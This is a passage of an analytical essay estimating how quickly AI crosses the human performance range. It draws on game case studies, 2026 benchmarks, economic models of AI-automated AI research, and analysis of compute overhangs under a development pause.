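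| Go | 1987 or earlier | 2017 | over 30 years |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (high professional) | about 20 years |
| Limit Texas hold 'em | 1997 (above average) | 2015 | 18 years |
| ImageNet image recognition | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) measures the time from the first complete chess program to the year when a program, Rybka 1.2, was rated higher than any person had ever been. AI Impacts did not use Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov as the end point, because winning one match does not show that the computer was the stronger player overall.

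The end point for draughts is more lenient, because the program Chinook became champion in 1994 without ever beating Marion Tinsley, the best player in the game's history. They drew six games before Tinsley withdrew with cancer. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* adds that researchers solved the game in 2007 by working out how both sides can guarantee a draw from the starting position. After that, a program could be unbeatable and still get better at exploiting weak opponents.

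AI crossed the human range in Go slowly overall but quickly at the end. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relied on informed guesses for the early years, when programs seldom entered tournaments and so had no ratings. According to Slate Star Codex, the best program of 1997 won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old who had given it a large head start. By September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in an even game. Six months later, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, by four games to one. After decades of slow progress, a developer who planned to stop between the levels of an ordinary professional and a world champion would therefore have had less than a year to do so.

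The start and end dates for StarCraft, a strategy video game, are both less certain. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, based the start date on conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The end date is when AlphaStar beat, 5–0, a professional who had finished about thirteenth in that year's championship circuit. Many observers complained that AlphaStar won because it could give commands faster and more accurately than any human. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thought they were mostly right, though he found the comparison harder than it looked. *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, in Scientific American, reports that the following summer AlphaStar ranked in the top 0.15% of 90,000 European players, which put it among the best 135 or so but still below the very best.

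ImageNet is the exception in the table, partly because of how AI Impacts measured people. The task is to name the object in a photograph within five guesses. For the beginner level, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image* (2020) used five people from its staff and their friends, whose median score was 81%, an error rate of 19%. The top human level was the 5.1% error rate of the better of two researchers who had practised on a few hundred pictures. A neural network called AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3% in 2012, and a later network reached 4.5% in 2015. The best chess player comes from millions of people who have competed since childhood, but nobody sorts ImageNet pictures for a living. With a similar population of picture sorters, the best would probably have made fewer errors and AI would have taken longer to cross the range. *AI Performance on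 Human Tasks* defined the range as twice to half the usual human error rate and still found that AI crossed it in only four years.

Most of the slow cases are games, which have simple rules and a clear score, but there is a little evidence from other tasks. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* also estimates that AI took 14 years, from 2005 to 2019, to go from beginner to average human level at summarising texts, though the programs at the start only picked out existing sentences and those at the end wrote their own.

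### Chess at a constant pace

Chess has the best data, because its rating system gives a number to every level of play. The system is called Elo, and a difference of $d$ points between two players predicts the stronger player's average score per game, counting a draw as half a point:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

Players 200 points apart can expect to split the points about 76 to 24, whether they are novices or grandmasters. Programs rose from about 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, and the best one in July 2020 had a rating of 3558. The yearly gains within and above the human range were

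$$\frac{2902 - 800}{49} \approx 43 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{3558 - 2902}{14} \approx 47.$$

The difference is too small to count as an acceleration, given how unreliable the early data are. The starting figure comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, for which AI Impacts could find no source. Another unsourced chart shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950, before any complete chess program existed. Starting from that figure would lower the pace within the human range to about 34 points a year and make the later pace look more than a third faster. Human and computer ratings are also only roughly comparable, since humans and computers mostly play separately.

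With either starting point, chess programs did not slow down on reaching the level of the best human, as Bostrom predicted for AI in general, but they did take decades to cross the human range. At 43 points a year, a program needed 16 years to get from a beginner's 800 to an average player's 1500, another 16 to reach a professional's 2200, and 15 more to pass Kasparov's peak of 2851. A policy of stopping at professional level would have had about 15 years to take effect before programs outplayed everyone.

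### Why the crossings were slow, and whether they still would be

Slate Star Codex, whose author had found Yudkowsky's diagram convincing, tried to reconcile it with the long time AI took to cross the human range in these cases. It suggested that the brain may be so specialised for other work that people play chess very inefficiently. Similarly, a child whose powerful computer is locked to Minecraft can build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, but it will be extremely slow. On this theory, weak players use hardly any of the brain's capacity for chess and strong players use much more, which would make the range wide. The author thought self-driving cars were a problem for this theory, because driving uses abilities that evolution did build, such as recognising objects and moving around them, yet progress there had also stalled between the worst human drivers and the best.

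He found the data most consistent with the explanation that people are so far above other animals that even modest differences between people are large. The human range would then also be wide in fields such as planning and politics, and steady progress would take a long time to cross it. But if evolution got so far in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists, just as it is easy to make a hydrogen bomb bigger after inventing the first one.

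One of his readers suggested that the sample was misleading because people hold contests between humans and computers only where both have a chance. Tasks such as arithmetic, where computers crossed the human range almost instantly, never got a case study, so the average over the famous cases overstates the typical crossing time. This seems right, so the table shows that slow crossings are common but not how common they are.

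The pace of progress has changed as well. In the formula $T = W/r$ for the time AI spends in the human range, $W$ is the width of the range in years at today's pace, and most of the 49 years in chess passed at a slower one. Suppose that hardware for chess improved 1.5-fold a year throughout and that better software was worth another 1.5-fold, as hippke found for Stockfish. Over 49 years the two together come to

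$$(1.5 \times 1.5)^{49} \approx 10^{17}.$$

At the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues estimate for current AI, developers would achieve the same increase in about 17 years, or about nine if only the hardware gains count. These are not forecasts, because nobody knows whether research or management needs a similar increase. But they suggest that AI could now take a decade or so to cross a human range as wide as the one in the games with long crossings, and much less time to cross one like ImageNet's.

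### General models in 2026

The case studies concern programs that each performed a single task, but the small-target argument is about general systems. The closest evidence on general systems comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. Scores on several benchmarks have risen very fast.

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test set in interactive environments. When it was released in March 2026, people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up, he reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

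*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on something closer to ordinary work, real freelance projects that clients had paid for. It measures how often the agent's result is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Thirteen months later Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), about twice the score of the company's earlier Claude Opus 5.5.

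In the same month, Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra an average grade of 65% against that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 a grade 17 points higher. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

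ARC-AGI-3 measures progress towards the human range better than progress across it, so the first two results don't establish that AI crossed the range very quickly. People could already solve everything in it, so a model that goes from 1% to 100% has caught up with them on these environments, and the score can't rise any further. Chess shows how a score with a ceiling can hide large gains. If chess programs had been tested only by their score against the Rybka of 2006, a program of equal strength would get 50%, and the best program of 2020, which was 656 rating points stronger, would get about 98%. Another gain of 656 points would raise the score only to 99.9%, and somebody who saw only the percentages would conclude that progress had nearly stopped. The 30-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two results is another reason for caution, because it came from changing the set-up around the same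 model.

The Remote Labor Index is further from saturation, but a pass rate of 41.3% does not put a model at the 41st percentile of freelancers, because the professionals in the comparison each worked in their own trade. An excellent designer who attempted every project in the index, from design to data analysis, might well fail most of them. A model that passes 41% could be at professional level in some trades and useless in others, or slightly unreliable in all of them.

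Better reliability alone can produce a jump of this size. If every project consists of 20 steps and one bad step spoils the result, a model that gets each step right with probability $p$ passes a fraction $p^{20}$ of the projects. For the pass rate to rise from 2.5% to 41.3%, $p$ has to rise from about 83% to about 96%. That cuts the errors per step to about a quarter, which is a real improvement but much smaller than the sixteenfold rise in the pass rate. The same arithmetic might partly explain Epoch AI's finding, because work can earn 82% of the marks and still contain a flaw that an employer would not accept.

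Language models in particular may also spend some time within the human range because they start by learning to predict text that people wrote, and far more of it is ordinary writing than work by people like Einstein. Imitation could quickly bring a model to a broadly human level, after which developers have to find other ways to improve it. Yudkowsky said in 2025 that he had underestimated the distance from village idiot to Einstein, but that it was still less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. Five years is far longer than Bostrom's few moments, but short compared with the time countries often need to agree on a treaty.

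### What uneven abilities do to the target

These results also bear on Kelly's claim that a mind that does everything will do nothing as well as a specialist. Claude Fable 5.2 scored high on both abstract puzzles and freelance projects without anyone building a separate system for each, so generality has reduced performance less than he expected. He was right that abilities would be uneven. GPT-6.2 Astra can solve every environment in a reasoning test, but it fell short of an employee on every task Epoch AI gave it.

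Slate Star Codex had proposed this kind of unevenness as another explanation for the slow crossings. A self-driving car has faster reflexes than any person and never gets lost, but in 2017 it coped badly with ice or with animals running onto the road. Its average ability was within the human range, even though few of its separate abilities were. Long after Deep Blue's victory, people could still find types of chess position that computers handled badly, and a human and a computer together could outplay either alone. The author remained puzzled that the averages were so often near human level.

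Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this pattern "strange intelligence" and expect it to persist as AI improves. A system may have superhuman insight in a field and still make mistakes there that few people would make. They conclude that one absurd error doesn't show that a system lacks great general ability, and that an excellent IQ score doesn't show that it has any ability outside such tests. They also discuss the philosopher Susan Schneider's point that even if intelligence had a single scale, so that AI had to pass the human mark on its way up, a system at that mark would not need to resemble a person. It could be far better at some things and far worse at others.

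If people want to stop AI at human level, the target depends on which ability triggers the stop. If the trigger is the last ability to reach the human standard, most of the others will be well past it by then. Chess programs passed that standard in 2006, and by 2020 the best one was rated 676 points above the human record, almost as far as a professional is above an average player. If the trigger is the first worrying ability, AI may still be unable to do most jobs, and developers and their customers will have a strong reason to continue. In November 2026, a rule based on ARC-AGI-3 would already have required a halt, but one based on Epoch AI's standard for employees would not.

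Because AI's abilities are uneven, its performance on whole jobs can also jump when the separate abilities improve gradually. If a job takes a person 100 hours, and AI can do 90 of those hours' work in a few minutes but can't do the rest, a person using AI finishes in a little over 10 hours, about ten times as fast. If AI then learns to do the rest just as quickly, the whole job takes minutes, which is several hundred times as fast. The weakest skill may have improved only slightly and slowly, but someone who measured only finished jobs would see AI suddenly go far past human level. How often this happens depends on how many jobs have only one or two parts left that AI can't do. Epoch AI's list of weaknesses suggests that research, including AI research, still had several in late 2026.

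## How AI that does AI research shortens the crossing

AI research differs from other jobs AI might take over because it produces better AI. A model that writes code for its developer's experiments helps the developer find a better training method. The next model then does more of the work, so the next method arrives sooner. This loop raises the speed-up $r$ in the formula $T = W/r$ while AI is still crossing the human range, so the last part of the range could take much less time than the first.

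The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research already exists in a weak form. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff using chatbots to write short pieces of code between 2023 and 2025, then handing whole files to coding agents. By mid-2026 Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. More code doesn't mean proportionally more progress, and Thomas Kwa, whose argument METR summarises in its *Notes* (2026), infers from this eightfold increase that coding agents make each researcher somewhat more than twice as productive.

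The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains why it might not. Ideas get harder to find, so even if AI did all the research, each improvement could take longer than the last. The paper looks instead for self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without more human researchers or compute. The small-target argument doesn't depend on such acceleration, but if progress does accelerate, people who extrapolate from the current pace will overestimate the time remaining.

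### When progress accelerates on fixed hardware

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, asked what would happen if AI automated AI research and the stock of chips stayed the same. Better software would let those chips run more AI researchers, or better ones, while each further improvement would take more research than the last. Let $A$ be software efficiency, which doubles when the same result takes half the compute, and let $R$ be all the research effort so far. If

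$$A \propto R^{q},$$

then each doubling of cumulative research multiplies efficiency by $2^q$. Progress accelerates if $q$ is greater than one, so that a doubling of research more than doubles efficiency.

Suppose AI researchers running on a fixed set of chips need 12 months to double the research done so far. The next doubling takes twice as much work. If $q$ is one, the same chips can now do twice as much work per month, so the next doubling also takes 12 months. The table gives the times for other values of $q$, assuming for simplicity that developers upgrade the AI researchers only at the end of each doubling.

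| $q$ | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 12 months | 18 months | 28 months |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.4 months | 9.1 months |
| 3.6 | 12 months | 2 months | 10 days |

Eth and Davidson concluded from the history of software research that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In the follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden used a central value of about 1.2 for $q$ and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range runs from progress that fizzles out to progress too fast to react to. They gave about a 60% chance that such an episode would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years. Both papers draw heavily on the same historical estimates, so their agreement adds little evidence.

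This version of the condition assumes that twice the software efficiency yields twice the research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that link separately. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, and their condition is

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The first term compares how fast software efficiency and research effort grow. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the term is about one. The third term, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, measures how capability responds to efficiency, and their value of 6.5 means that tripling efficiency adds about seven points on the index. The middle term, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, is the percentage increase in research effort per point. To keep the loop going, those seven points would have to triple research effort, which requires an increase of about 15% per point.

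The economists used engineers' reports of their own productivity to estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, seven points multiply research effort by about 1.9 instead of three, so the loop was not self-sustaining on the data they had in September 2026, though they think the gain per point is rising. The underlying reports vary widely. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while the figure in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Mythos Preview model is roughly four times. The assumption that research effort triples each year may also be out of date, because OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

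An acceleration can also start and then stop. Suppose that training consists of two processes, each using half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process comes to need no compute at all, the total falls only by half. Other improvements are limited because code that already gets 50% of a chip's possible performance can at most double it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts". A spurt might still be enough for the small-target argument if it came while AI was near human level. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the economists add that they don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

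### One equation for the takeoff period

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan puts the loop and the growth of hardware into a single equation:

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \varphi(F)\,(xK)^{\varepsilon}.$$

$F$ is the capability of the best model. It is 0 for the "Automated Coder", an AI that fully automates software engineering, and 1 for an AI that beats top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The takeoff period is the time $F$ takes to go from 0 to 1. $K$ is the developer's total compute and $x$ is the share used for capability research, so that research gets $xK$. The exponent $\varepsilon$ determines how much extra compute helps. The function $\varphi(F)$ is the research productivity of a model with capability $F$. It represents the feedback loop in the equation, because a better model gets more research out of the same compute.

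In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so it grows eightfold in 18 months. He sets $\varepsilon$ to one half, so eight times the compute makes research $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8, times faster. Research productivity also rises tenfold over the takeoff period, and together these make research 28 times faster at the end than at the start. Capability therefore rises slowly for a year, reaches the halfway mark after 15.1 months, and covers the upper half of the scale in about three more months.

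Gan took the 18 months as an input from the judgement of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, and chose the constant in $\varphi$ to reproduce it. The tenfold rise and the value of $\varepsilon$ are also illustrative. Half of the capability scale doesn't correspond to any known amount of ability, because $F$ is an index without units. A different index could put the halfway mark at another date for the same AI.

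The equation is more useful for comparing the causes of the speed-up. The durations below are its solutions with Gan's constant kept and one or both causes removed.

| Compute | Research productivity | Takeoff period | Upper half of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months | Rises tenfold | 18 months | 3 months |
| Fixed | Rises tenfold | 32 months | 8 months |
| Doubles every 6 months | Constant | 30 months | 9 months |
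| Fixed | Constant | 81 months | 40 months |

If progress stayed at its first-day pace, the takeoff period would last 81 months instead of the scenario's 18, so the average speed-up is $81/18 = 4.5$. More hardware and better AI researchers contribute about equally. Either alone would shorten the period from nearly seven years to about two and a half.

### Whether experiments hold the loop back

Many researchers doubt that AI progress could keep accelerating on fixed hardware, because new training methods need testing and the tests use chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments.

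Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what follows if experiments are the only thing that matters. Their measure of progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. They assume that the horizon $Y$ depends on training compute $C$ multiplied by algorithmic efficiency $A$, and that experimental compute $E$ produces better algorithms:

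$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how much more compute helps, and $\beta$ how quickly ideas get harder to find. If $E$ grows steadily, the growth rate of $A$ settles at $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of $E$. Training and experimental compute have grown together, and the horizon has grown at a constant rate along with them, so its growth rate must be

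$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_{\text{compute}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the response of the horizon to training compute. Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon, because developers get smaller increases in their training runs and also in the experiments that improve their methods.

OpenAI projects that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. The three researchers calculate that on that path, AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

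Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the theory on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, two families whose members differ in size but share training methods. A single value of $\gamma$ explained about 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after a correction for how much data each model had seen. That supports the link between compute and time horizon, but it doesn't test whether AI researchers could replace experiments, because the study assumes they can't. They state that their theoretical model rules out a software-only acceleration, so its result isn't evidence against one.

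Their appendix sketches what changes if research depends on labour as well as compute. For example, suppose the two matter equally, both had been growing at the same rate, and $\lambda/\beta$ is one. If compute growth then halves while labour keeps its pace, growth in the time horizon slows by 37.5% instead of 50%. AI workers would cancel the slowdown if they made the research workforce grow two and a half times as fast as before.

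Nobody knows whether labour can replace compute to that extent. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find out in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, companies could replace compute with labour fairly easily. In another, which allowed for the growing size of experiments on leading models, adding more of either helped little without more of the other. The dispute is largely about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If a method that works on a small model often fails on a large one, the experiments have to grow with the models.

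Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a fixed cluster could run nine times as many experiments after two years. This answers the objection if researchers can keep experimenting at today's level of capability, but much less well if every useful experiment has to be near the frontier. AI systems doing the research might also choose better experiments and so learn more from each chip-hour, but they would still have to run those experiments.

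Data could be a bottleneck too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of published methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times more efficient, while better model designs and training recipes had made it only 3.7 times more efficient. If the same is true of large models, skill at designing networks would not be enough to make the loop strong. AI would also have to get good at finding, filtering or writing training data, which it may well be able to do.

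Hardware limits constrain the passage through human level less than they first appear to, because hardware keeps growing unless somebody stops it. Software therefore doesn't have to produce all the progress in a takeoff of one or two years. Hardware limits are a stronger objection to predictions that progress will stay explosive for many years on the same chips.

### Limits outside the laboratory

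Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the outside world limits how fast AI can progress. Much of the knowledge an AI needs isn't written down, so developers get it by deploying a system, seeing where it fails and improving it. Self-driving cars took about two decades because companies had to test them over thousands of miles, then hundreds of thousands, then millions. A faster computer can't shorten a clinical trial either, and organisations take years to change how they work.

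AI research escapes some of these limits. It happens mostly on computers inside a few companies, and a company can use a new model internally on the day it finishes training, without waiting for regulators or customers. Many research results are also easy to check, such as whether a program runs faster. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for skills that such research doesn't use. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating "narrow" capabilities, which help AI research, from the "broad" ones that the rest of the economy needs. Only the narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so AI might quickly surpass the best people at optimising software while improving at management or medicine no faster than before.

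That would make overshooting likely if "human level" means the level of AI researchers, but less likely if it means the level of people in most jobs. It would do little to reassure anyone worried about control, because the skills that might improve faster include programming and mathematics.

### Signs of acceleration in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, beginning with GPT-3.5. Companies normally keep this figure secret. It measures how well a model predicts text, in this case a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not seen in training, and it falls as prediction improves. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical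 probability a model gives to the correct next token had been rising by about 2% a year and is now rising by about 17%.

AI-run research could produce such a break, but so could a backlog of human research. The forum user gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the accumulated work of its human researchers and then used compute it already had but had lacked a working method to exploit. That would be a small hardware overhang inside one company. The fall since late 2022 averages about 0.05 a year over the whole period, less than a third of the recent pace.

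The data fit this explanation quite well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell a long way by GPT-6.2. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small.

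Loss is also an incomplete guide to capability because it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) explains this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he published Anthropic's own loss curve in response. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, yet *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. At the rate Cunningham and colleagues use, a developer would need roughly thirty times the effective compute to gain those 22 points through pretraining. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) say it is plausible that later training alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. The sevenfold figure is therefore good evidence that one component of progress sped up at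 one company, but it is weak evidence that AI caused the change and doesn't estimate how fast AI will move through the human range.

METR studied the cause more directly at Anthropic, where it had unusual access. It estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.7. If the speed-up stayed at 1.7, a human range that takes six years to cross at the historical pace would take about three and a half.

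Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind this estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it was open to several interpretations.

Reasoning training may also explain the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an earlier speed-up on three of four measures at about the time developers introduced reasoning models, when AI agents were still too weak to have done much of the research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, with entries up to late 2026), the blogger nostalgebraist notes that this first acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled, but only in late 2025. Each company had one doubling, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning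 training later. The public trend alone doesn't distinguish the two explanations, but METR's judgement deserves some weight because it had access to internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not.

### What forecasters now expect

The METR report was the biggest reason the AI Futures Project sharply changed its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Depending on the forecaster, they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman researcher before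 2029.

They reached the new date by several methods. In the table, "research taste" means skill at choosing what to work on and which experiments to run.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
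| Extend the growth in research speed-up per capability point | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The full model gives the earliest date partly because it includes the loop, while the straight-line extension of research taste leaves out any further speed-up from automation. When the forecasters also required the model to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, it gave a later date.

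Most of these methods use data from Anthropic or METR's reading of it, so they provide less independent confirmation than their number suggests. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause, several of the dates are too early. The forecasters' own model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November, and they have not settled on why it missed. The loop may be stronger than they had assumed, or the 1.7 figure may be wrong.

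Their forecasts have erred in both directions. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made only a small further change in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Forecasters outside the group have predicted later dates. Kwa's simplified version of the group's model, built in February, put 99% automation of AI research at about 2032.

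For the small-target argument, the time between milestones matters more than the date of any one milestone. Forecasters who expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, and give roughly even odds that AI will surpass top experts in everything by the end of that year, must think the second could follow the first within months. That interval depends on how strongly AI progress feeds back into itself once AI has taken over the research, which has not yet happened at any company. METR's figure of 1.7 is for AI that still works alongside people. The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

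## What happens when development pauses and hardware keeps growing

The usual technical objection to a deliberate pause is that hardware would keep improving in the meantime, so the pause might only postpone such a rapid crossing and make it even faster. Developers would resume with more compute and progress faster than they would have without the pause, so people would have less time with AI at each level of capability.

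### Who makes the objection

The forum post *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* explains the worry by imagining a worldwide ban on all progress in AI capabilities that begins tomorrow and ends completely after five years. Hardware keeps improving during the ban. Once the ban ends, developers can train systems with far more compute than before, and capabilities grow extremely fast, or jump, until they are back on their previous trend. If that is right, the ban makes little difference to how capable AI is a few years after it ends, and mainly compresses the missing years of progress into a much shorter time.

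In February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used the same idea as a reason not to delay AGI. His essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe, and that building AGI soon would probably make the takeoff slower, "due to less of a compute overhang". Shulman and Sandberg had made a similar argument in 2010, that a late arrival would be more abrupt. Altman's essay also suggested that the leading developers might at some point have to agree to limit how fast the compute for new models grows.

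One reader of the thread found the claim confusing because developers in 2023 could still have used much more compute than they did, so AGI built then would have had plenty of room to expand. Another reader thought Altman had a delay in mind. If everyone stopped work for ten years, hardware might improve so much that AGI could run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The first reader replied that "ten-year timelines" could then mean either that researchers work for ten years before succeeding, or that they stop for ten years and build AGI almost immediately afterwards. If developers keep working, they can use new hardware as it arrives, so less of it accumulates unused than during a pause.

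Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* contrasts the argument with Altman's later push for more chips. A comment by its author under the forum copy, *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety*, adds that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. The criticism is fair for overhang at arrival, since more chips mean more copies of the first human-level system. It is weaker for overhang after a pause, because chips do not accumulate unused if a developer trains on them as soon as it gets them. Altman's conduct also does not show whether the argument is correct.

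By 2026 people were mostly using the argument against proposals for a moratorium. Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. In one, hardware and algorithms improve during the pause, and when it ends the accumulated surplus causes explosive advances that are riskier than steady progress would have been. People would also have missed the chance to learn from living with weaker AI. In his extreme version, the pause lasts until dangerous models or superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, and then nobody can govern them.

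Some supporters of slowing down also worry about overhangs. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that governments and companies should prepare to restrain AI development, but he lists overhangs as one way this could backfire. He worries more that restraint would concentrate power or give authoritarian states an advantage.

How soon Bostrom's extreme case could arise depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose that running a dangerous model takes $300,000 worth of equipment and that a hobbyist would spend $3,000, so the cost has to fall a hundredfold. If compute per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year and nothing else changes, that takes about 11 years. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed by two-thirds each year, it takes about three years.

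But somebody has to train a model before anyone can run it. On the same assumptions, a training run that costs $1 billion when the pause begins would cost $10 million after those 11 years, or three with better methods, and many companies could afford that. The cost would fall to $3,000 after 31 years, or eight and a half with better methods. Whoever enforced a long pause would therefore have to deal with small organisations well before hobbyists, unless somebody leaked a trained model.

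### How much faster developers would go

We can calculate the size of the effect with the takeoff model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. If compute doubles every six months, research capacity (the square root of research compute) doubles every twelve months, so its monthly growth rate is $\gamma = \ln 2/12$.

Reaching a given milestone takes a fixed total of research capacity, added up over time. It doesn't matter whether the developer supplies that capacity early or late. By month $t$ of the takeoff period, a developer that never pauses has accumulated an amount proportional to $e^{\gamma t} - 1$. If it pauses at month $z$ for $\delta$ months, it misses the amount that it would have accumulated in between:

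$$C = e^{\gamma(z+\delta)} - e^{\gamma z} = e^{\gamma z}\left(e^{\gamma\delta} - 1\right).$$

It has to make up this shortfall before it can reach any later milestone. If a milestone would have arrived at month $t_0$ without the pause, it arrives at month $t_p$ with it, where

$$e^{\gamma t_p} = e^{\gamma t_0} + C.$$

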